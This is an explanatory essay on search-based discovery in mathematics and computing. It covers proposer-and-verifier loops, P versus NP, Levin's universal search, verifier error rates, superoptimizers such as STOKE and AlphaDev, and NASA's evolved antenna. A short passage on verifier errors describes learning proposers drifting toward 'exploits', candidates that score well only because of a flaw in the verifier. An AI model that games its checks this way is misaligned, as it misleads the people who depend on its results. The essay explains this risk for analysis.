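# Cheap automated verifiers and search-based discovery in mathematics and computing

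## Searching by proposing and checking: terms and basic arithmetic

Search-based discovery uses two programs to find algorithms, mathematical objects and proofs. One proposes many candidate answers, and the other tests each candidate and keeps those that pass. The history begins in 1987, when a search program found short machine-code routines. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of famous conjectures along with files that let a computer check every step. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe much of mathematics as search, in which finding a pattern means filtering a vast space of possibilities and proving a theorem means looking for a path from known facts to the statement.

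Fields differ widely in the tests they have for checking a proposed answer, in how much time or money one run of the test takes, and in how often the test is wrong. The main question about searching by proposing and checking is whether a test's running cost and error rate explain where the method has succeeded. The arithmetic behind this question is simple.

Deciding whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 59 add up to exactly 108 is a case of the subset sum problem. Six numbers have 64 subsets (counting the empty one), and a program can add up each subset and compare the total with 108. It will find that 23, 38 and 47 work, which anyone can confirm with two additions.

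The part of the search that produces the subsets is the *proposer*. It may list every possibility in order, mutate earlier candidates at random, or be a trained network or a language model. The part that adds and compares is the *verifier*, which can be any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer. In the simplest loop, the proposer makes a candidate, the verifier passes or fails it, and the proposer makes another. Many searches also feed the scores back to the proposer, so that the next candidates resemble the better earlier ones. Here the score could be how far a subset's sum is from 108, but a good score can mislead the search. The numbers 14, 31 and 59 add up to 104, only 4 short, yet none of them belongs to the answer.

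With 60 numbers instead of six, there are about 1.15 × 10^18 subsets. Each check still takes at most 59 additions, but a machine that checked a billion subsets a second would need about 36 years to check them all. A better method splits the list into halves, tabulates the roughly one billion sums of each half, and looks for a pair of sums, one from each half, that adds up to the target. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer with enough memory. The whole gain comes from organising the candidates better, since the verifier is unchanged.

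### Proof checkers, exact evaluators and simulators

A proof checker reads a statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the steps before it. The AI companies used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, for their 2026 proofs. In Lean, one small program, the proof kernel, makes the final decision. A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee than any other verifier, because an accepted theorem holds in all its cases, even when there are infinitely many. A rejection shows only that the proof has a fault, and the statement may still be true.

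A verifier can also accept a proof of a formal statement that differs from the one its author had in mind. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he warns that a person can translate a theorem into Lean wrongly, and Lean will then certify a different theorem. Chen and Jiang credit formal verification with "absolute reliability", which is fair for the steps of a proof, bugs in the kernel aside, but too strong for whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

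An exact evaluator computes the property of interest itself, with no approximation. Examples are the program that adds up a subset and a program that counts the edges in a proposed network of points. If the evaluator accepts an object, the object has the property. In mathematics that can be enough to prove a theorem, because the existence of a *construction*, an explicit object such as a graph or a packing of spheres, proves a bound. But the theorem covers only that object. A packing of 50 spheres in a box shows that 50 fit, while whether 51 would fit is a separate and usually much harder question. A program that works with rounded decimals is not quite exact, and a search for record-breaking objects tends to lead to cases where the rounding error matters.

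A simulator approximates how a candidate would behave, such as how far a bridge would sag or how long jobs would wait in a data centre. A good score guarantees good behaviour in the model. How well it predicts the real bridge's behaviour depends on the simulator's *fidelity*, which is how close its scores are to the true behaviour. High average fidelity is not enough, because a search that keeps the top scorers also favours candidates that the simulator overrates.

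### Why an answer can be easier to check than to find

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain the asymmetry with Sudoku, where filling the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose someone at Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program can check it quickly by looking up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

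Complexity theorists place such questions in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can *answer* quickly without being given evidence. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook introduced on 4 May 1971, according to *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022).

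Subset sum, the friends problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether a statement has a proof of at most a million lines is also an NP question, since a proof checker can test the proof once somebody writes it down. This is the basis of a joke Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that whoever proved P = NP would collect $7 million instead of $1 million by using the result to solve the other six Millennium Prize problems. Other questions have no obvious short evidence. A list of names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, for example, but it is unclear what short evidence could prove that no group of 301 exists.

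Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems finding a solution is harder than checking one. According to Fortnow, the question was still open on 3 December 2026, although AI systems had settled several closely related questions that autumn.

One of those was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)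 that the OpenAI algorithm doesn't speed up subset sum, because rewriting a subset sum question as 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best method for subset sum still takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps.

The algorithm has no practical use for 3-SAT either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that even the better of the algorithm's two versions is a plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input with that many. Szeider also found that the Lean statement expresses the paper's intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound.

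The other result pointed the opposite way. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This means that circuits built only from additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, without growing faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow concludes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result offers no technique for handling the full power of computation, and that P versus NP remains far out of reach "for man or machine".

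Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure of that last part. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far".

Part of the evidence for the gap has always been that many clever people looked for fast algorithms and failed. That kind of evidence became weaker in the autumn, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar conjectures. Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi had just finished a textbook on hard problems with chapters built on all three, and Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026) concedes that those chapters are obsolete. P ≠ NP is still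 a belief, though it has more behind it than those conjectures had, since a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for tens of thousands of others.

Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle whether a particular search is practical. P and NP classify problems by their worst cases as inputs grow without limit. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold even if programs do well on the instances people care about. A search needs checking a solution to be easier than finding one on the specific instance, and enough computing power to find one.

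### What a budget buys

If each candidate costs a fixed amount to propose and a fixed amount to check, then

candidates tried = budget / (cost of proposing + cost of checking).

Suppose the compute budget is 1,000,000 CPU-seconds, which is one processor core running for eleven and a half days or a thousand cores for about 17 minutes. Suppose also that each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The table shows the outcome for three checking speeds, first with proposals that take almost no time to generate (random mutations, for example) and then with proposals that take a second each.

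| Cost of one check | Candidates tried, free proposals | Expected successes | Candidates tried, 1-second proposals | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,001 | about 1 |
| 1 second | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 seconds | 1,000 | 0.001 | 999 | about 0.001 |

When proposals take almost no resources to generate, the resources needed to check each one can alone determine whether the same project yields a thousand solutions, has a 63% chance of finding at least one, or has a 0.1% chance. This is the simplest reason to expect something like the "verifier's law", the claim that AI progress on a task follows how easy its answers are to check.

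If each proposal takes one second, cutting the check from 1,000 seconds to one second still multiplies the number of candidates by about 500, and cutting it again to a millisecond about doubles them. Further cuts gain almost nothing, since a check that took no time would raise the count from 999,001 to 1,000,000, a tenth of one percent. A month spent making a millisecond verifier faster is therefore wasted if the proposer is a language model that needs a second per answer.

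A slow proposer can still save time overall if its candidates are more likely to be right. The expected computing time per solution is the time to propose and check one candidate, divided by the probability that the candidate is right. If random mutations take no time to generate and a millisecond each to check, and one in a billion succeeds, a solution takes a million CPU-seconds on average. A model that takes ten seconds per proposal but succeeds once in ten thousand tries would need about 100,000 CPU-seconds, a tenth as much.

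These calculations assume that every candidate has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Later candidates are less likely to succeed than the formula implies if the proposer repeats itself, and more likely if it learns from the scores.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described a way to search with a verifier and no idea of where to look. His universal search tries every possible program as a potential solver and gives shorter programs more time.

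The schedule runs in phases. In phase 1, each one-bit program runs for one step. In phase 2, each one-bit program gets two steps and each two-bit program gets one. In general, phase *k* restarts every program of length *L* up to *k* and gives it 2^(*k*−*L*) steps. When a program halts with an output, the verifier tests it, and the time for the test counts toward the program's step limit. The search stops at the first output that passes.

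Suppose a three-bit program solves the problem in eight steps, including checking. It gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4, four in phase 5 and eight in phase 6, where it succeeds. If the programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, phase *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps in total, so the six phases take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps. By the same calculation, if a program of length *L* solves the problem and takes *t* steps to run and have its answer checked, the search finds a solution within about 4 × 2^*L* × *t* steps.

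The factor 2^*L* depends on the solving program, not on the size of the problem. As instances grow, universal search is therefore slower than the best program by only a constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist.

The constant factor makes the search impractical. A 100-bit program, about as long as the word "approximately", gets one step in every 2^100, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would take 40,000 years to run the program's first step. Useful algorithms are thousands of bits long.

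The formula shows how a good proposer shortens the search. Levin's schedule in effect gives each program of length *L* a probability of 2^−*L*, and the search time is the solver's own running time divided by that probability. The same division applies to any other way of assigning probabilities. If a proposer gives the right 1,000-bit program a probability of one in a million, it reduces the factor multiplying the solver's running time from about 10^301 to 10^6. The proposer's probabilities can come from any source, as long as the verifier can recognise the right answer.

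### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the verifier has been perfect. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is right, and let *f* be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier approves a candidate that lacks the wanted property. If the verifier passes every right answer, the share of accepted candidates that are right is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which is very nearly

*p* / (*p* + *f*)

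when both numbers are small.

Suppose a fraction *p* = 10^−6 of candidates are right and the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction *f* = 10^−4 of the bad ones. A billion candidates then contain about 1,000 right answers and yield about 100,000 false acceptances, so 99% of what the verifier accepts is wrong. For half of the accepted candidates to be right, *f* must fall to one in a million, the same as *p*. For 99% of them to be right, it must fall to about one in a hundred million. The verifier has to be stricter when right answers are rarer, and the most interesting discoveries are rare almost by definition.

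If a second verifier has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the combined error rate falls to 10^−8 and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 1% to 99%. A second simulator adds little if it is built on the same wrong equation as the first, because it will make the same mistakes.

*f* also changes during a search. Some false acceptances are *exploits*, candidates that score well because of an error in the verifier. A proposer that learns from its scores gets the same reward for an exploit as for a solution, so if exploits are easier to find, it will produce more and more of them. An error rate measured on random candidates can therefore greatly underestimate the rate among candidates produced late in a search.

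A fast but error-prone verifier can still be useful when a strict one rechecks what it accepts. In the earlier example of a million CPU-seconds, if proposals take no compute and a one-millisecond check has a false-acceptance rate of 10^−4, the search ends with about 101,000 accepted candidates, 1,000 of them right. Running an error-free one-second check on all of them takes another 101,000 CPU-seconds, a tenth of the original time, and leaves the 1,000 right answers. Using only the error-free check for the original million CPU-seconds would have found one. When the only automated verifier is a simulator, the second check requires building the candidate and measuring it.

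## Faster machine code found by search, from 1987

Superoptimization is the search for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. An ordinary compiler translates source code into instructions and improves them with hand-written rewriting rules, which usually gives better code but rarely the best possible. A superoptimizer generates entire instruction sequences and checks whether each computes the same function as the original. From the start, most superoptimizers have run a fast, fallible check first, then a slow, strict one on the candidates that pass.

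### Massalin's exhaustive search

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a short piece of machine code for the Motorola 68020 processor and tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until one matches the original. Because every shorter program has already failed, the match is as short as the chosen instruction set allows.

The paper's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage six. The search found four:

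```
add.l  d0,d0     d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l d1,d1     d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0        d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1,d1     d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The registers d0 and d1 are 32-bit storage slots inside the processor. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends in d1. The carry is a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed beyond the 32 bits.

| After | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
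|---|---|---|---|
| add | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| subx | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| addx | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The top bit of a negative number is 1, and the first instruction doubles the number, which pushes that bit into the carry. The second sets d1 to −1 if the carry is set and to 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. The third sets the carry unless the input was zero, and the fourth combines the two results. The code has no conditional jumps, which some processors execute slowly.

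Massalin's first version turned each candidate program into a Boolean formula and compared it with the formula for the original program. It checked about 40 programs a second and could only search programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on test inputs instead. For the sign function, these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Most candidates failed on the first or second input, so this version could test 50,000 a second. Massalin checked the programs that passed every test by hand and never found a wrong one.

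With this version, the search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours, but the faster check explains only part of the gain. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) says Massalin's longer searches used 10 to 15 instruction types. Each extra instruction therefore multiplies the number of candidates by at least ten, so a check 1,250 times faster allows about three more instructions. Much of the remaining gain must have come from pruning. Massalin's program skipped any candidate containing a sequence with a known shorter equivalent, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X.

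The tests were also weaker than Massalin's clean record suggests. If the third instruction of the sign function is replaced with plain `neg`, which ignores the incoming carry, the program still passes every test. It is wrong for only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, −2,147,483,648, where it returns −2.

### How a solver proves two programs equal

An equivalence checker would catch that error. For code without loops, it writes each output bit of both programs as a formula over the input bits. It then combines these into one formula that is true whenever the programs disagree on some output bit. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true, searches for an input that satisfies this formula. If it finds one, the programs differ on that input. If it proves that none exist, the programs agree on every input.

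Take x\*2 and x+x for three-bit numbers, and call the bits of x, from the top, *a*, *b* and *c*. Multiplying by 2 shifts the bits one place left and drops the top one, so the output is *b*, *c*, 0. Addition works column by column:

- In the lowest column, *c* + *c* leaves 0 and carries *c*.
- In the middle column, *b* + *b* + *c* leaves *c* and carries *b*.
- In the top column, *a* + *a* + *b* leaves *b*, and the final carry drops off.

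The sum is also *b*, *c*, 0. The programs could differ only if *b* ≠ *b*, *c* ≠ *c* or 0 ≠ 0, so the solver reports that no input makes them differ. With 64-bit numbers the formulas are longer, but the same method works without trying all 2^64 inputs.

The method fails on loops because the number of iterations can depend on the input. A checker can write out the loop body ten times, say, but the resulting formula doesn't cover an eleventh iteration. To cover every iteration, the checker needs a separate proof that each one preserves some useful property.

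Memory is hard to model in a formula because two addresses may be the same. If a program writes to one address and then reads from another, the value it reads depends on whether the two are the same. The formula has to cover both cases for every such pair.

### From enumeration to random search

Granlund and Kenner's GNU superoptimizer of 1992 kept Massalin's method of generating instruction sequences by length and comparing their results on test inputs. The comp.compilers message *Superoptimizer* credits Massalin with the idea. Granlund and Kenner used the program to find jump-free sequences for the GNU C compiler, gcc.

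Joshi, Nelson and Randall introduced Denali in a preliminary report in 2001 and published it in full in 2002. It used an automatic theorem prover to apply rules that preserve a program's meaning, such as replacing x\*2 with x+x, and to look for the fastest result. Every candidate was correct as long as the rules were, so Denali didn't need tests to filter out wrong programs. It was meant to produce nearly optimal code for inner loops and critical subroutines. Its weakness is that the search can reach only programs that the rules lead to, and an expert has to think of the rules.

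Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, went back to enumeration but searched for thousands of improvements at once. They collected short sequences from compiled programs, ran each on two random machine states and stored it under a fingerprint of the results. They could then compare a new candidate with the entire collection by computing its fingerprint and looking it up in a table. They put matches through 18 more tests and finally through a SAT solver.

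Counting programs that differ only in the names of registers and constants as one, and dropping instructions that have a faster equivalent, cut the number of three-instruction programs to check from 162 billion to 3.1 billion. At the search's rate of 500,000 candidates a second, checking them all takes under two hours instead of nearly four days.

Bansal and Aiken, unlike Massalin, found candidates that passed every test but failed the proof. Random tests almost never make two registers equal or two addresses coincide, so they miss errors that appear only in those cases. The finished database sped up small numerical loops by factors of 1.7 to 10 over gcc, partly through special instructions that gcc did not seem to use. The gain on full programs was 1 to 5%.

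STOKE, the system that Schkufza and colleagues built, gave up exhaustive search. It makes a random change to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and compares costs before and after:

cost = correctness penalty + running-time penalty.

For the correctness penalty, STOKE runs the program on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's, then adds extra penalties for crashes. The running-time penalty is the sum of the instructions' typical delays. A program with a lower total penalty always replaces the current one. A program whose total is higher by Δ replaces it with probability e^(−0.1Δ), so one that is worse by 10 still has a 37% chance. Accepting some worse programs helps the search get out of dead ends.

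The solver runs only when every bit matches on every test. It completed well under 100 proofs a second on the paper's benchmarks, while STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second. Running all 32 tests on every candidate would allow about 15,000 candidates a second, and STOKE gets through more because it abandons a candidate once its penalty is too high to accept. When the solver finds an input on which the programs differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

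Counting wrong bits also guides the search, which a yes-or-no proof cannot do, but it can guide the search toward a wrong program. For a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero is off by only one bit per test. STOKE failed to build that function from scratch, along with two others for which a similar wrong program scores well.

STOKE's best-known result is a program for one step of Montgomery multiplication, a method for arithmetic with large numbers used in the encryption library OpenSSL. Given 116 lines of unoptimized code, STOKE found an 11-instruction program that ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's most optimized version and slightly faster than OpenSSL's handwritten code. The gcc version used four multiplications, while STOKE's used one instruction that produces the full 128-bit product. No chain of small, meaning-preserving changes leads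 from one version to the other. To find the new one, STOKE first searched from random instructions for any correct program, then searched for a fast one.

Schkufza and colleagues report that the solver verified this program. They also explain that the solver could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications, so STOKE treated multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Two programs that are equal under that assumption are equal in fact, but the assumption is too weak to prove that four multiplications are equivalent to one, so the Montgomery proof must have used some further fact about multiplication.

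STOKE handled only loop-free code. On a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, it improved the loop body but did not keep the current address in a register between iterations. The resulting code was slower than gcc's.

### Solver-checked rewrites in a compiler

By the 2010s solvers were fast enough to play a larger part in the search. *Souper* (2017) presents a superoptimizer for LLVM, an open-source compiler framework used by many programming languages. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate code, which sits between the source program and the machine instructions. It takes a fragment that computes an integer and looks for a more efficient replacement. In an example from *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020), the compiler has already established that a variable isn't zero, so Souper replaces a test for "not zero" with the constant "true".

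Solver-based synthesis often keeps a small set of tests as well. The synthesizer finds a program that works on a few example inputs, and the solver looks for an input on which the program fails. If the solver finds one, the synthesizer adds that input to its examples and tries again. Each added input rules out every later candidate that fails on it.

LLVM's developers added some of Souper's discoveries to the compiler by hand. Compilers can also use Souper directly, because it stores its results. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) reports that this added about 10% to compile time in a preliminary experiment with the stored results already loaded. However, each stored rewrite applies only to one pattern of instructions with particular constants and number sizes.

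Alive2 checks optimizations but does not search for them. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it takes a function before and after LLVM has optimized it, and either proves the change valid or shows inputs on which it goes wrong. Because there is only one candidate per function, using tests to filter candidates first would help little.

Alive2 checks refinement, which is looser than equality. In C, for example, signed integer overflow is undefined, so a compiler may replace "x + 1 > x" with "true" even though the two can differ on a real processor. A checker that required equality would reject many legitimate optimizations. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) aimed for no false alarms and accepted that Alive2 would miss some errors, since it unrolls loops only up to a limit. Alive2 still found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's test suite.

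Fully verified search has sped up ordinary software only modestly. *Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) searched for better uses of instructions that process several numbers at once, and formally verified every rewrite. On average, it sped up the benchmarks of a library for large-number arithmetic by 7.3% and a standard set of general programs by 1.5%.

### AlphaDev and the replies to it

In June 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced AlphaDev, which uses a trained neural network as the proposer. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) sets up the search as a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction to the program. The player receives the program so far and the contents of registers and memory after running it on test inputs, and earns a reward for correct outputs and for short or fast code. The network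 learns from earlier games which moves look promising.

AlphaDev's main target was sorting three, four or five numbers, a step that larger sorting routines repeat many times. It sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and five numbers in 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, it matched the best human version at 28 instructions. It could save an instruction in the three-number sort because one comparison was redundant. Once an earlier step has ensured B is no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B.

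AlphaDev checked correctness by running the program on test sequences. For sorting, this can be a complete check, because the behavior of code that only copies and compares numbers depends only on their order. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) argue that testing a program on every order of *n* different numbers therefore proves it correct for all inputs.

Their argument overlooks ties. A two-number sort could save the smaller number in a spare register with two conditional copies, one for "first is less" and one for "first is greater". When the numbers are equal, neither copy happens, and the register's old value ends up in the output. Such a program sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly but fails on 5, 5. The three-number program that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties, and testing for them takes little computation because it only raises the number of patterns for three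 numbers from six to 13.

DeepMind's team translated the new routines into C++, and LLVM adopted them in its standard sorting library, the first change to those routines in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five elements and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. They attribute the gains to the saved instruction and to code without conditional jumps.

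Ullrich and Hack's timings suggest that avoiding jumps matters far more. When sorting three numbers, a simple C++ sort with conditional jumps took 27.7 milliseconds. Another handwritten version, which the compiler turned into jump-free code, took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's took 6.7.

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved by brute force that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, responded with a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction one without jumps. Both use instructions outside the small set that AlphaDev appears to have searched. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the claim for that set. Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version that ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's, although recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions.

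More importantly, Ullrich and Hack challenged the need for a neural network. Their program enumerates partial programs, merges those that behave identically on every order of the inputs, and prioritises those that already produce the same result from many of the orders. It ran on a laptop, while AlphaDev used up to 16 specialised AI processor cores for training and 512 further processes to play the games.

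| Numbers to sort | Enumeration, notebook | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |

For sorting five numbers, enumeration and AlphaDev each examined about six million programs, but enumeration was faster because it needed much less computation per program. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, since its search rules were designed specifically for sorting and its fastest setting can discard programs of the shortest possible length. AlphaDev's method is more general, and also produced a routine for decoding stored data that ran about three times as fast as the human version.

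Exhaustive search also found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers, whereas AlphaDev gave only one. In the timing test, the fastest of these programs took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. For four numbers, two weeks of enumeration proved that the standard 20-instruction method (not counting loads and stores) is the shortest possible. For five numbers, the best enumerated program took 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 16.2 for AlphaDev's.

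Solver-based synthesis did much worse. The quickest such method found a three-number sort in 0.87 seconds, but none found a four-number sort, even when given a week on a larger machine. STOKE did not find even a three-number sort from scratch. Ullrich and Hack presented the work in the distinguished papers session of a compiler conference in March 2025.

### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can propose much longer programs than enumeration can reach. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a benchmark of 8,072 assembly programs and a model trained by reinforcement learning to speed them up. The model's programs passed the tests 95.0% of the time and ran on average 1.46 times as fast as gcc's most optimized code. Most of the 23 models evaluated achieved little. Passing the tests does not prove that a program is equivalent to the original. The same limitation applies to language models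 that write GPU kernels, short programs for graphics processors, when they are scored only on tests and timing.

*EquiBench* (2025) measures how well language models judge whether two programs are equivalent, using pairs that include some from STOKE. A model's answer can be wrong without any sign of the error, so it cannot replace a solver's proof.

STOKE needed tests because it generated proposals so quickly that running the solver on each one would have slowed the search. A language model takes longer to propose a program, so a solver that takes a few hundredths of a second could check every candidate with little added delay. Tests would save little time, though a failing input could still help the model correct the program. Checking every candidate with a solver works for short, loop-free fragments. For whole programs with loops and memory, the solver may never finish, or may cover only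 the first few iterations of each loop.

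## Designs evolved in simulators, and simulator errors, from the 1990s

From the 1990s, most engineers who used search to design hardware such as antennas and amplifiers scored the candidates in a simulator and built only the few that did best. They could not prove that a design would work once built, whereas a solver can sometimes prove that a new program is correct because machine instructions have exact definitions.

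### Genetic programming and Koza's circuits

Most of these searches were evolutionary. They kept a population of candidates, made changed copies of the better ones, and repeated this for many generations. Genetic programming applies the idea to programs, which it stores as trees. The formula (x + 3) × y, for example, has a multiplication at its root and two branches, one for x + 3 and one for y. New trees come from two operations:

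- Mutation replaces a random branch with a new one. Replacing the 3 with x × x gives (x + x × x) × y.
- Crossover swaps branches between two parents. If the other parent is y − (x × 2), swapping "x + 3" with "x × 2" gives (x × 2) × y and y − (x + 3).

Replacing one whole branch with another always produces a valid formula. A fitness function serves as the verifier by scoring each program, and programs with better scores get more offspring.

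John Koza's group used the method to design analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages. Here each tree is a set of building instructions. *Automated design of both the topology and sizing of analog electrical circuits* explains how these instructions develop each circuit step by step from the same simple "embryonic" circuit. A modified version of SPICE, a widely used circuit simulator, then calculates how the finished circuit behaves, and a user-written program compares this behavior with the requirements. The search therefore chooses both the wiring and the size of each component.

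The populations contained up to hundreds of thousands of circuits, so simulation took most of the computing time. If 500,000 circuits evolve for 100 generations and each simulation takes a second, the search takes 50 million seconds of computing, which is 19 months on one processor or nine days on 64.

Koza's group called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, equaling a result that a journal had published as new, or winning a regulated contest against people. By about 2004 the group had re-created six circuits patented since 2000 and had applied for patents on two new controllers. Re-creating a patented circuit is easier than inventing it because the searcher already knows that a solution exists and what it should do.

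In *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (2004), Koza, Jones and colleagues linked the progress from toy problems to patented inventions to five order-of-magnitude increases in computing power. One would expect this link if the number of checks a computer can run limits a search. The group also improved its methods over those years, so computing power can't explain all of the progress.

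### An antenna for three satellites

The best-known design from this period is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5), which flew three satellites about half a metre wide. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide and send a usable signal over a broad range of directions at two frequencies.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two searches. One stored an antenna as a list of coordinates. The other stored it as a tree of drawing commands, which either added a wire of a given length or turned the drawing direction by a given angle around one of three axes. Both searches designed only one arm and made the full antenna from four copies, each a quarter turn from the next.

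The team simulated the radio waves with a program called NEC4. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long, so during the search they modeled it as an infinite metal plate. Afterwards they simulated the best designs again on a plate with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

Lohn and colleagues also took precautions against errors. In the search that used drawing commands, the program simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This penalised designs that would work only if built perfectly. The mission required a gain (signal strength in a given direction) of at least 0 decibels, but they set the search's target at 0.5 to allow for simulator error.

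The team built the best antenna from each search and measured each one in a test chamber at NASA. The antenna from the search that used drawing commands met the requirements for gain. It reflected slightly more of the signal back into the cable than the rules allowed, which the team blamed on a mismatch with the test equipment. Lohn and colleagues call the antenna "100% compliant", but they were relying on a prediction for the reflected signal.

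Then NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to send some signal straight up. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the four-armed design could not do this, because its symmetry cancels the signal in that direction. Further search among four-armed antennas would not have helped, so the engineers switched to a single unbranched arm and rewrote the fitness function. They had a new antenna in less than a month. It passed its chamber test and on 22 March 2006 became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

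A contractor had designed a conventional antenna, with wires wound into a helix, for the same mission. The satellite carries two antennas. In tests on a model of it, two helices reached 38% efficiency, one helix and one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that both evolved antennas from the first round outperformed the contractor's.

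However, the two sides had somewhat different targets. According to Lohn and colleagues, the contractor concentrated on strong signals at low angles, which the mission's managers wanted but did not strictly require. The managers accepted the helix even though it missed part of the formal requirement.

The simulator was good enough for this job because the physics of currents in thin wires is well understood. The same group later evolved an antenna for a NASA communications satellite. Linden and colleagues say that laboratory measurements of the antenna "correspond well with simulation".

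### Thompson's circuit, tested on a real chip

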